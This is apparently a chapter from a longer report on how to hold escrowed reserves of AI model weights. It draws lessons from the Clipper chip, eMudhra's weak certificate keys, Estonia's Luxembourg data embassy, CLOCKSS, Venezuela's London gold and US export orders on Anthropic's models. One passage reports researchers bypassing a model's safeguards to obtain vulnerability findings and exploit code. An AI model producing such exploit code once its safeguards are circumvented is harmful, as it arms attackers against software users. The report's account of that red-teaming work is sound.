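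### The Clipper chip and two agencies of one government

On 16 April 1993, the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip designed with the National Security Agency. It was supposed to give the public strong encryption while letting investigators with legal authority listen in. Manufacturers could choose whether to use it. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and the government planned to split a copy of each key between two agencies.

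The splitting was simple and sound. Suppose a chip's key is 1011, shortened from 80 bits to four. One agency gets a random number, say 0110. The other gets the number that marks where the key and the random number differ, which is 1101. Either piece alone could belong to any key, but comparing the two gives back 1011. This is a 2-of-2 scheme. A wiretap would have worked as follows:

1. At the start of each call, the phone sent a 128-bit field with the temporary key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key, plus the chip's serial number and a 16-bit checksum.
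2. Investigators recorded the call, read the serial number with a key common to all the chips, and certified to both agencies that they had legal authority for the wiretap.
3. Each agency released its piece of that chip's key.
4. The investigators' equipment combined the pieces, recovered the temporary key and decrypted the call.

In February 1994 the government named NIST, which is part of the Department of Commerce, and a division of the Treasury as the two holders. Critics objected that both were in the executive branch and answered to the same president. The investigators who would request the keys also answered to him. Neither agency had the standing of a court, and people who wanted a request granted could overrule or replace an official who refused it.

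The release procedures did little to reassure critics. Investigators had to certify that they had legal authority, but the procedures gave the targets of surveillance no rights, and violating the procedures would not by itself make evidence inadmissible. Once investigators had a chip's key, they could also technically decrypt every call from that phone that anyone had recorded, whether or not the warrant covered it. The government promised equipment and rules to prevent this, but this protection also depended on trusting the government.

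The split offered some protection. A corrupt official at one agency couldn't sell keys without help from the other, and a burglar would have had to break into both. But it gave no protection against the danger that most worried the critics, a decision at the top of the government to abuse the system. A model reserve with its shares split between a ministry of justice and a ministry of finance would have the same defect, because one government would control both.

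Clipper had other weaknesses. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze showed that users could defeat the escrow and keep the encryption. Each message carried a field that let investigators recover its key, and the receiving chip checked only a 16-bit checksum to decide whether that field was genuine. There are 65,536 possible checksums, so a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts couldn't examine it freely. Foreign customers had little reason to buy phones whose keys were held by the US government. The scheme was voluntary, so people with something to hide could use other encryption.

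Hardly anyone outside the government bought the phones. In July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell that a future system could let private companies act as escrow agents, which conceded part of the critics' argument. By 1996 the original plan had effectively failed, though the administration kept looking for other ways to retain access to encrypted messages. Because so few people used the chip, nobody found out how the two agencies would have behaved under pressure.

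### eMudhra's one-byte keys

eMudhra is an Indian certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. Browsers trusted its root certificates, and it used these to authorise intermediate keys that signed certificates for individual sites. In October 2026 an independent researcher who goes by "Wayne" revealed that he had worked out eight of its intermediate private keys. Schneier (2026), in *Compromised TLS Certificates*, lists them: 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. A proper key of this type is a number with up to 116 digits.

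Finding such a key takes no skill once someone thinks to try. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the public key is a fixed starting point on a curve added to itself as many times as the private key specifies. Nobody can work back from the public key to a private key of 116 digits, but an attacker can find a private key of 4 in a few steps by repeatedly adding the point to itself and comparing each result with the public key. Within 237 steps, the attacker would have all eight keys and could have forged certificates that many programs would accept for almost any website.

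Financial Express (2026) summarises the company's own report on how it happened:

1. On 30 April 2025, at a key generation ceremony in India, a hardware security module correctly generated 16 intermediate key pairs. Some were for sites in the United States and Europe. Shipping the hardware there would have meant delays, so eMudhra decided to transfer the keys themselves.
2. Its engineers wrote a Python script to encrypt, or "wrap", each key for the journey and unwrap it at the other end. They rehearsed the round trip that April with the module's certified security mode switched off.
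3. After unwrapping a key, the script read its value incorrectly from the computer's memory, cut it short and created a new key from what remained.
4. The shortened copy had almost the same label as the original, and staff sent it to be certified by mistake.
5. Nobody tested the strength of the keys or compared the certified public keys with the ones from the ceremony. The company admits that either check would have caught the error.

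The weak certificates then passed two audit cycles, and the weak keys went unnoticed for almost a year and a half. A shortened private key still matches the public key computed from it, so its signatures are valid and every routine test succeeds. Another eMudhra mistake from the same spring was easier to detect, because an invalid signature fails as soon as anyone checks it. Monitoring picked up six eMudhra revocation lists with invalid signatures on 5 June 2025, according to an incident report on the bug tracker of Mozilla (2025), the maker of the Firefox browser.

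Browser makers blocked all eight certificates, and eMudhra announced it was leaving the global certificate business. On 7 November 2026 it revoked eight more key pairs, of the older RSA type, because it couldn't establish that staff had followed its rules when handling them. It had previously said those keys were unaffected. The accounting firm KPMG is due to finish an independent review by 4 December, so some details may change.

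Nobody had to steal the private keys in this case, because they were so short that anyone could work them out from the published public keys. The same bug could harm a model reserve in two ways. If custodians encrypted the weights with a correct 32-byte data key but split a shortened copy of it into shares, the shares could not decrypt the weights, and the first test restore would reveal the problem. If the script shortened the key to one byte before the custodians encrypted the weights, every test restore would succeed, but anyone with a copy of the encrypted file could try all 256 possible keys and open it within minutes, even if the holders renewed their shares every year.

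### Applying this to a reserve of model weights

Custodians should count the people or bodies that can act independently, which requires more than a list of key holders' names. The record for each share should give the holder's employer, the country whose courts can reach the share, the owner of the machine or account that stores it, and the software that reads it. Suppose any three of five shares can open a deposit. Two are stored in different data centres under one company's cloud account, and a third is held by someone who works for that company. The list shows five holders, but the company can probably open the deposit by itself. It can also block access, because the other two shares aren't enough.

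The threshold must be low enough that the key can still be recovered if some holders die, lose their shares or refuse to take part. Requiring holders to prove each year that they still have their shares, as IANA does, shows which shares need replacing while enough others remain to replace them. Custodians should also agree in advance what to do if nobody can travel, so that they don't have to improvise by giving shares to whichever staff live closest.

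Custodians need to rehearse recovery, preferably with one or two randomly chosen holders absent and without the depositor's help. At Multichain, an exercise without the chief executive would have revealed the problem immediately. Rehearsals can also create risks, as at eMudhra, where the weak keys were by-products of a practice run. Custodians can do most of their practice with a small dummy file and a key whose label can't be confused with the real key's, and restore the actual model less often.

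Custodians should move keys with tools that outsiders have reviewed, and prove before and after each move that the key is the same. A common method is to encrypt a fixed block of data with the key at both ends and compare the results. This reveals a key that changed during the move, but not one that was weak from the start, so custodians also need to check, when they generate the data key, that it has its full 32 bytes and comes from a properly tested random number generator. Two teams should run these checks with separately written software, which makes them less likely to make the same mistake, and they need to finish before anyone erases the original.

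## Reserves held abroad: Estonia's data embassy, the CLOCKSS archive and Venezuela's gold

One government can overrule every key holder who lives under it, so a reserve meant to survive the capture of that government needs some custodians abroad. Several institutions already keep valuable property in other countries. Estonia stores copies of its state databases in Luxembourg. A group of publishers and libraries runs CLOCKSS, a closed archive of scholarly writing with copies on several continents. Venezuela deposited gold in London and has been unable to use it since 2019.

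### Estonia's data centre in Luxembourg

Estonia provides most of its public services online, so losing its databases would stop much of the state from working. In 2017 it arranged to keep copies in a government data centre in Luxembourg, an arrangement usually called a data embassy. According to Estonian World's *Estonia to move ahead with the "data embassy" concept*, the aim was to be able to run services from abroad during a huge cyberattack or an invasion, as well as to store copies. GovInsider reports that the plan covered ten priority databases, including the treasury's information system, the business and pension insurance registers and the database of identity documents. The move was still under way in June 2019, when six more databases were due to follow by September (Euronews, 2019).

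The prime ministers of Estonia and Luxembourg signed the data embassy agreement on 20 June 2017. The bill to approve it, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), contains the full text and an explanation for Luxembourg's parliament. According to the explanation, the data centre is not legally an embassy, and the Vienna Convention of 1961, the main treaty on diplomatic relations, doesn't apply to it. The two governments therefore wrote protections similar to the convention's into their agreement.

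| Article | What it provides | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Luxembourg supplies a working data centre space for an agreed rent and admits Estonia's authorised representative | |
| 3 | No Luxembourg official may enter without the representative's approval, and the space is exempt from search and seizure | Officials can presume approval in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action |
| 4 | Luxembourg must protect the space as well as it protects itself | |
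| 5 | Estonia's equipment and software licences are immune from every form of legal process | Covers only what Estonia puts there to run the data centre |
| 6 | All data that Estonia stores there count as its state archives and are exempt from search and seizure | |
| 8 | Three arbitrators settle any dispute the two sides can't resolve themselves | Choosing them can take more than three months |
| 10 | Either country can end the agreement | It must give 24 months' notice |

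The agreement gives no immunity to people. If an Estonian engineer living in Luxembourg knew the password to the servers, the agreement would not stop a local court from questioning her.

The agreement also doesn't specify who holds the keys to any encrypted data. Article 6 lets Estonia use any encryption it likes in its official communications, and no article obliges it to give Luxembourg a key. Only people Estonia has cleared can reach the servers, whose location is secret, according to OpenGov Asia's *Estonian government approves agreement with Luxembourg* (2017). But if the only keys were in Tallinn, an invasion could leave Estonia with unreadable copies abroad. Estonia could sensibly keep a spare key in a third country, perhaps in an ordinary embassy.

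### What depends on the host, and what depends on Estonia

Patrick Houtsch, who ran Luxembourg's government IT centre, told Euronews that the immunity was the innovative part. He said Estonia could have rented storage from any cloud company, but without the same guarantees. But Estonia has those guarantees only because Luxembourg agreed to them, and Luxembourg's police are still physically able to force their way into the data centre.

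Estonia could then demand arbitration. If Luxembourg refused to appoint its arbitrator, Estonia would have to wait three months before asking the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint one. But copying the 2.1 TB weight file priced earlier takes less than five hours over a one-gigabit connection. Luxembourg has good reasons to keep its word, since it is Estonia's ally in the EU and NATO and wants a reputation as a trustworthy place for other people's data. With a less dependable host, a depositor would have to rely on encryption instead of the treaty.

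The two-year notice period is generous by comparison, and it leaves enough time to move a file if somebody is still entitled to collect it and another host is willing to take it. Custodians of a model reserve should have that second host under contract from the start, because the government that ends the arrangement may want the reserve to disappear.

The data embassy's main weakness as a safeguard against a captured government is that Estonia's government appoints the authorised representative, who decides who may enter. If a captured government replaced that person, Luxembourg would have to admit the new representative, who could copy the data or wipe the disks. The agreement protects the Estonian state only from outsiders, because its drafters had no reason to protect Estonians from their own government.

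A private developer couldn't obtain this protection by itself either, because a state would have to make the deposit. On a literal reading of the agreement, weights that Estonia stored in Luxembourg would become Estonian state archives no matter who had trained the model. But article 7 forbids uses that don't fit the agreement's purpose, and Luxembourg might object that a company's AI model has little to do with Estonian state data. So a host would have to agree explicitly to hold a reserve of model weights.

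Article 10 also covers the case where the agreement has ended and nobody can tell who represents Estonia. Luxembourg must then look after the data as it would its own archives and give them only to "a legal representative of the Republic of Estonia". The agreement doesn't specify how Luxembourg should choose between two people who both claim to be that representative.

After the Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, Britain refused to hand over the gold that Estonia's central bank had kept in London. But in the late 1960s, the British government sold the gold of all three Baltic states to settle British claims against the Soviet Union. It gave them replacement gold in 1992, after they regained independence. A host that destroyed the last copy of a model's weights couldn't replace it.

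### Tests and imitators

Before it chose Luxembourg, Estonia had tried running services from outside the country. In 2014 it worked with Microsoft to put the president's website and the official law gazette on Microsoft's public cloud. Public websites are an easy case because their contents aren't secret and nobody has to recover a key first. The 2017 agreement doesn't require either country to rehearse a recovery from the Luxembourg servers. An agreement for storing model weights should include that requirement.

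Other governments have copied the arrangement or offered to act as hosts. Monaco signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that lets foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centres remain subject to the customers' home law. In 2023 India's finance minister offered to host data embassies in GIFT City, a financial zone in the state of Gujarat.

Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law, published in April 2025, would let foreign states use data centres on Saudi territory under their own laws. The draft is mainly meant to attract computing business, but this arrangement could also be useful for storing and running a preserved model. A state that used it would have the readable weights on machines in Saudi Arabia and would depend on the Saudi government to keep honouring the exemption.

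### CLOCKSS and its twelve copies

Journals used to survive because hundreds of libraries had them on paper. A library that subscribes online may have no copy, so the articles can vanish if the publisher closes. The CLOCKSS archive is a response to this risk. Its name is short for Controlled LOCKSS, and LOCKSS stands for Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe, an approach Stanford University's libraries began in 1999.

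Publishers either let CLOCKSS copy their websites or send it their files (CLOCKSS, 2022). By November 2018 it held more than 30 million journal articles and 75,000 books, with copies on 12 servers at academic institutions around the world (Society for Scholarly Publishing, *How Does an Archive Guarantee "Forever"?*, 2018). The archive is "dark", meaning nobody may read an item until the board decides to release it.

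CLOCKSS's hosts have included universities in the United States, Canada, Britain, Germany, Italy, Japan, Hong Kong and Australia. CLOCKSS advertises this spread as a way to keep the contents intact, and it wants them to withstand political and economic disruption as well as technical failure. If one country banned a journal or cut a university's budget, the hosts elsewhere would still have everything.

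The nodes also look for damage in one another's copies. Ingenta's *The CLOCKSS Archive* describes them as "mutually-distrusting" systems that continuously check the data they have in common. In the version of the LOCKSS method that Petros Maniatis and colleagues published in 2003, a check works roughly like this:

1. One node picks a random number and asks a sample of the others to vote on a particular item.
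2. Each of them combines the random number with its own copy and sends back a hash of the result. The number is new each time, so a node that has lost the item can't reuse an old answer.
3. The node that called the vote does the same calculation on its own copy and compares the results.
4. If nearly all the others agree with it, it does nothing. If nearly all of them disagree, it assumes that its own copy is damaged, fetches the faulty part from one of the others and checks again.
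5. If the votes are more evenly divided, the software alerts a human operator, because random decay rarely damages many copies in the same way and somebody may be tampering with them.

The nodes also limit how often they vote, which makes it hard for an attacker to change many copies quickly.

This kind of voting is useful when nobody has a trusted record of the original. But if an attacker controlled most of the nodes, the honest minority could "repair" good copies with bad ones. A model reserve can avoid this because each host can check its copy against the depositor's fingerprint and needs the other hosts only for repairs.

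Hosts can repair damaged blocks from one another's copies only if the encrypted files are identical. Encrypting each host's copy with a different key would help prove that the copies are separate, but it would prevent these repairs. The depositor could get both benefits by encrypting the bundle once with the data key, then adding a second layer of encryption with a different key for each host. Each host could remove its own second layer when another host needs a block.

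Keeping twelve copies is an easier decision for CLOCKSS than it would be for a developer with unencrypted weights. A publisher might lose some subscriptions if its old articles leaked, but thousands of readers have already had copies of most of those articles.

### How the board releases an article

CLOCKSS is a charity whose board represents 12 libraries and 12 publishers. According to its *Access Policy*, only the board can declare a "trigger event", the finding that allows a release. The basic condition is that no provider still offers the material on the web, perhaps because a publisher has failed, withdrawn a title or suffered a disaster on its platform.

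At least 75% of the board members, or 18 of 24, have to vote in favour, and no more than two may vote against.

| For | Against | Not voting | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| 17 | 0 | 7 | No |
| 21 | 3 | 0 | No |

Neither the libraries nor the publishers can release anything alone, because the 18 votes needed must include at least six from each group. Three members can block a release even if the other 21 want it. A CLOCKSS (2023) policy bars members from voting where they have a conflict of interest, which presumably excludes anyone from the publisher whose journal is at issue.

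After a vote to release, staff extract the material from the archive and pass it to one or more institutions that put it online. CLOCKSS's *Extracting Triggered Content* names Stanford and EDINA, a centre at the University of Edinburgh, as volunteers for this. The publisher can choose a Creative Commons or equivalent licence, which lets anyone republish the material. If it doesn't reply within 30 days of being notified, the board chooses the licence. The publisher consented to release when it joined, so the board doesn't have to find a defunct company's owners to get permission. This is an improvement on the common form of software escrow, where one objection from the supplier can delay a release.

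CLOCKSS had released 53 titles by November 2018. *CLOCKSS*, an online description of the archive, gives a total of 64 by March 2020. That is a tiny share of the tens of thousands of titles in the archive, but it means that the board and the engineers have released titles dozens of times.

The condition for a release is also unusually easy to check, because any board member can search for an article and see that it is gone. No similar search would show whether someone has captured an AI developer.

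The veto would also make a model reserve's board more vulnerable to pressure. Suppose each of 24 board members independently has a 5% chance of being pressured into voting against a justified release, the same invented rate used earlier for dishonest key holders. The chance that at least three give in, enough to block the release, is about 12%. Pressure from one government would hardly be independent, so the risk could be much higher if three members lived in its territory. If the board dropped the veto but kept the 75% rule, a government would have to win over seven members instead of three to block a release. Custodians could enforce a plain 18-of-24 rule by splitting the data key, whereas a rule that counts votes against needs somebody to run the vote honestly.

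The board's membership would also need more thought. Publishers have little to fear from the release of another publisher's discontinued journal. AI companies on the board of a model reserve could vote for a release to gain a competitor's trade secrets, or against every release to avoid setting a precedent for their own models. Universities, courts or auditors might be safer choices for most seats.

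CLOCKSS's funding is another useful precedent. Publishers pay an annual fee plus a charge for each article or book, and libraries also contribute, according to The Scholarly Kitchen (2018). No single company can therefore close the archive by refusing to pay. CLOCKSS also has a plan for its material if the organisation fails, which Anthropic's promise to preserve its models still lacks.

### Venezuela's gold and its two central bank boards

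The Bank of England stores gold for dozens of countries. Venezuela deposited 31 tonnes there in 2008 (Padinger, 2026, *Why Venezuela can't access $4 billion in gold*). The Bank would normally follow the instructions of its customer, Venezuela's central bank. But two rival boards claimed to run that central bank, and they sent conflicting instructions.

The dispute goes back to the presidential election of May 2018, which Nicolás Maduro claimed to have won and the British government considered deeply flawed. In January 2019 the National Assembly, Venezuela's parliament, declared its president, Juan Guaidó, interim president of the country. Britain recognised him on 4 February. In July, Guaidó appointed a board to manage the central bank's assets abroad, and a week later Venezuela's highest court ruled the appointment void. The central bank in Caracas continued to answer to a board whose president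 Maduro had appointed.

In May 2020 Maduro's board sued the Bank of England for not following its instructions. The Bank asked the court to decide which board it should obey. This was reasonable for a custodian, because if it had given the gold to the wrong board, it might have owed the other almost $2 billion. Deutsche Bank had done something similar a year earlier with about $120 million that it owed Venezuela's central bank under a separate gold contract. The court appointed receivers to look after that money in the meantime.

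The case reached the UK Supreme Court, which gave its judgment, *"Maduro Board" of the Central Bank of Venezuela v "Guaidó Board"*, in December 2021. The judges didn't try to find out who was actually governing Venezuela. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. It is up to the British government to decide whom Britain recognises as another country's head of state, and the courts must treat its statement as conclusive. They quoted Lord Atkin, who wrote in 1939 that "Our state cannot speak with two voices on such a matter".
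2. Since 1980 Britain has normally recognised states and not governments. It can make exceptions, though, and it had clearly done so for Guaidó. By recognising him as president, it had necessarily stopped recognising Maduro.
3. English courts don't question the official acts of a foreign state's executive within its own territory. Guaidó had appointed his board in Venezuela, so they couldn't ask whether the appointment was valid under Venezuelan law.
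4. This protection doesn't extend to the rulings of foreign courts. A lower court therefore had to consider whether the Venezuelan judgments against Guaidó's appointments had any effect in England, but it couldn't follow a judgment that depended on Guaidó not being president.

The Court of Appeal had taken a different view in 2020, noting that Britain still had an ambassador in Caracas and had refused diplomatic status to Guaidó's representative in London. It thought this left open the possibility that Britain accepted Maduro as the person who in fact held power. The Supreme Court ruled that such dealings were irrelevant once the government had made a clear statement. A custodian could therefore have known who controlled the army, the ministries and the central bank's building and still have been wrong about whose instructions to follow.

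If the British government makes no statement about recognition, however, an English judge has to investigate which body actually carries out the functions of government. The Court of Appeal did not do this in its 2020 decision on the assets of the Libyan Investment Authority, which appointees of two rival Libyan governments both claimed. It relied partly on Britain's diplomatic relations with one of those governments, an approach the Supreme Court criticised in the Venezuelan case.

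### From the 2021 ruling to late 2026

In July 2022 the High Court ruled for Guaidó's board in *Deutsche Bank -v- Central Bank of Venezuela*, refusing to recognise the Venezuelan judgments. But his interim government disbanded on 5 January 2023, and Britain stopped recognising him without recognising Maduro instead, according to Linklaters' *Acts by Guaidó during his interim Venezuelan presidency*.

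In June 2023 the Court of Appeal upheld the High Court's decision anyway. Deka Chambers' *Should the judgments of the Venezuelan Supreme Tribunal of Justice be recognised* (2023) explains that the decision depended on whom Britain had recognised at about the time of the Venezuelan judgments. Guaidó's past appointments therefore remained valid even though no one recognised him as president any longer. The courts still had to decide who could act for the central bank from then on, and the gold stayed where it was.

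US forces captured Maduro in January 2026, and his deputy, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. Yvette Cooper, then Britain's foreign secretary, said in the following days that Britain still didn't recognise the Venezuelan government and that the Bank of England had to make its own decisions. After two earthquakes killed thousands of people on 24 June, Rodríguez asked for the gold to pay for rebuilding and wrote to King Charles III about it.

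In August Rodríguez's government and part of the opposition agreed to seek the gold's return together. By September they were close to a deal to move it to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to a Financial Times report summarised in finanzen.at's *Venezuela's $4B gold stash closer to leaving London* (2026). Her government would have legal control of the gold and might be able to borrow against it, but couldn't sell it immediately. The Bank of England replied that it still couldn't act until a British court decided who had authority over the account. The Foreign Office pointed out that the British government wasn't a party to the case.

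The negotiators were still working on it on 23 November, when they agreed on a plan that included meetings with senior British officials. Diario Libre's *Venezuela recibirá a delegado de Reino Unido* (2026) reports that Venezuela's ruling party announced on 27 November that one such official would visit Caracas. Three negotiators from each side would then travel to London. María Corina Machado, the opposition leader who won the Nobel Peace Prize, is not part of the talks, so a joint instruction still wouldn't represent everyone.

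On 28 November the gold was still in London, and The Rio Times' *Caracas Says UK Official to Discuss Gold* (2026) valued it at about $3.6 billion. The Supreme Court's figure in 2021 was $1.95 billion.

### Rival claims to a preserved model

If a developer had deposited a model in London in 2015 with instructions to release it to the Venezuelan parliament in an emergency, two bodies could have claimed it by 2018. One was the opposition-led National Assembly, elected in 2015, and the other was the National Constituent Assembly, essentially a rival legislature that Maduro created in 2017. Naming Venezuela's highest court instead wouldn't have helped, because the opposition claimed that its judges were corrupt and took orders from Maduro. Any emergency serious enough to open a reserve could easily leave two rival bodies claiming to be the institution meant to receive it.

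A depositor can avoid some of this by naming people or procedures instead of offices. The British courts had to deal with recognition because a state body owned the gold, and the authority of its board depended on who was president. If a contract entitled the holders of any three of five specified keys to receive a model, a court could probably enforce it without deciding who governed a country. Export rules, which the next section covers, might still prevent delivery to a foreign recipient. The named people would also need a way to choose their successors without state control.

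Unlike gold, a weight file can also be given in full to both claimants. The custodian makes two copies, and each side checks its own against the published fingerprint. If the purpose is to find out whether somebody has tampered with a model, this may even be better than choosing between the claimants, because both could put the same questions to the old version and outsiders could compare the answers.

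But if the reserve was meant to guard against one of the claimants, giving that claimant a copy defeats the reserve's purpose, and a court couldn't undo it as it could with gold. A custodian that can't tell which claimant is legitimate could instead keep the weights and run the model on its own machines to answer questions from both, like the escrow agent in a disputed release.

Refusing both claimants, as the Bank of England has done, is the cautious choice for gold. After seven years the bars are in the same condition and have risen in value, so whoever wins will get back at least what was there at the start. A model withheld for that long would be seven years out of date, and the emergency it was needed for would be long over. Someone could therefore disable a reserve without stealing or destroying it, by setting up a rival claimant to send the custodian a contradictory instruction, so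 that the custodian's lawyers block any release.

Spreading the custodians over several countries doesn't remove this difficulty. In 2019 Britain and the United States recognised Guaidó, while Russia and China continued to support Maduro. If custodians in London and Moscow had each held a complete, readable copy, they might have released the model to different sides, each obeying its own government. With a split key, they could instead have deadlocked. In a 3-of-5 scheme with two holders in countries that backed Guaidó and two in countries that backed Maduro, the fifth holder would have decided who got the model.

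## What a government can order a developer to do with its weights

Custodians abroad offer some protection against a captured home government, but that government can still give the developer orders. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers worldwide.

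### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The models had been out for three days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos has fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code exploiting one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. But according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models.

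Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains is a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the central passage, which required a licence to send the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The letter also covered "deemed exports", meaning the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, so Anthropic's own foreign employees also lost access unless they were permanent residents.

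The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply only by shutting out Americans as well. It publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it. Few executives would refuse, because deliberately breaking US export rules can carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

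Access came back in two stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5. It gave no such exemption for Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, 2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new safety filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*.

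The order suspended access to the two models, and for two weeks no customer could use either. It didn't seize the weights or require Anthropic to delete them, and none leaked. Anthropic's older models stayed online. A foreign parliament relying on a reserve that only the developer could run would also have lost access, even though the weights were safe.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

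The letter relied on two legal provisions, and neither fits it well. One lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreigner. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of Congress asked whether the department had gone through the interagency and public notice process they believed this provision required. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, according to S&P Global (2026).

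A more basic objection is that a customer who types a question and reads the answer never receives the model. BIS took roughly this view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Mayer Brown says those opinions were still on the BIS website after the June order. Congress was also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access and would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

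Commerce could reply that access does give away part of the model, because a user who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing. The export rules exclude object code from deemed exports, even though an engineer can, with enough work, reconstruct something like the source code from it. Distillation is a similarly laborious way to get at what the developer has withheld.

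Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The government lifted the controls a week later, so customers regained access to the models without a court ruling.

These arguments are about remote use, so they wouldn't help a foreign custodian who receives the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to the weights themselves is probably a release of technology. A custodian in the United States that keeps the file and answers a foreign court's questions has a stronger legal position, at least under the older opinions. But the June letter treated that kind of access as an export too, and a custodian with 90 minutes to comply would have to stop answering first and litigate afterwards.

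### The export rule for closed weights

In January 2025 BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* created a control specifically for model weights, ECCN 4E091 (an ECCN is a classification number on the export control list). It covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, unless the developer had published them. Very few models, if any, had crossed that threshold at the time. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* describes a companion provision that extended the control to certain weights produced outside the United States.

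An exception would have let developers send such weights to organisations based in 18 allied countries without a licence, subject to security conditions. Estonia and Luxembourg were not among those countries, so a data embassy like theirs would have needed a licence to hold a covered model in readable form.

The rule never had much practical effect. Companies were supposed to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to withdraw it. Many people, including contributors to the Harvard Law Review, thought the rule had already been withdrawn. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, corrected this in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The rule was still legally in force in May 2026 because Commerce hadn't taken the formal steps to repeal it.

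Commerce finally rescinded the 2025 framework in November 2026, in a new rule that is mostly about computer chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) both report the formal rescission, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the rule's effective date as 19 November. The repeal presumably removed ECCN 4E091 too, but a depositor should check the current control list before relying on that.

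If the entry has gone, a developer can probably send closed weights to a custodian in most friendly countries without a licence. It would still have to obey the general bans on dealing with sanctioned countries, blacklisted organisations and military intelligence users. It is less certain how long this freedom would last, because another "is informed" letter could end it for a particular developer in one evening. A letter worded like the June one would also cover "re-exports" and transfers within a country, so the developer might need permission just to move its deposit from one Luxembourg data centre to another.

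The November rule also affects custodians who want their own machines, because advanced chips now need a licence for export to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is based in the United States. A Brazilian university could therefore store a model freely but have trouble buying the servers to run it. Using an American company's subsidiary would avoid the need for a licence, but would put the servers back within the US government's influence.

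A separate part of the rule restricts foreign data centres that provide a lot of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of what BIS calls total processing performance. An NVIDIA B200 processor rates about 36,000, so the two eight-processor servers priced earlier come to

16 × 36,000 = 576,000,

less than 5% of the limit. A small reserve is unlikely to reach it.

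### Encrypted copies and foreign shareholders of the key

Encryption may keep the bulky part of a deposit outside the export rules altogether. Under section 734.18 of the export regulations, sending or storing technology or software abroad doesn't count as an export if it meets these conditions:

1. The material isn't classified.
2. It stays encrypted all the way from the sender to the intended recipient, and no third party receives the means to decrypt it.
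3. The encryption meets the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard or a successor, with proper key management, or is at least equally effective.
4. Nobody intentionally stores the material in Russia or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes China and Venezuela.

The sender and the recipient can be the same person. A developer could therefore encrypt a retired model in California, keep the key there and rent storage in Canada, Japan and Luxembourg, apparently without exporting anything. The hosts' ability to access the encrypted file isn't a release.

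Section 734.19, however, covers "access information", which includes decryption keys and passwords. If sending the technology would require a licence, so does sending the key, provided the sender knows that this will lead to an unauthorised release. A developer therefore can't avoid the rules by sending the encrypted weights first and the key later.

Neither section mentions split keys, and BIS doesn't seem to have published guidance on them. Suppose an American developer uses a 3-of-5 scheme and gives one share to someone in Canada and another to someone in Japan. The developer has a good argument that it has sent no access information, since two shares reveal nothing about the key. But if it gives a third share to someone in Luxembourg, the three foreign holders can together reconstruct the key. BIS could reasonably treat that third transfer as sending the key. It could also argue that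 the holders are third parties with the means of decryption, in which case the encrypted copies would lose their exemption.

A reserve meant to protect against a captured American government has to open even if every American holder refuses to help. In a 3-of-5 scheme, that requires at least three shares abroad. The arrangement with the fewest export problems keeps three shares in the United States, so the two abroad can't open the reserve without American help.

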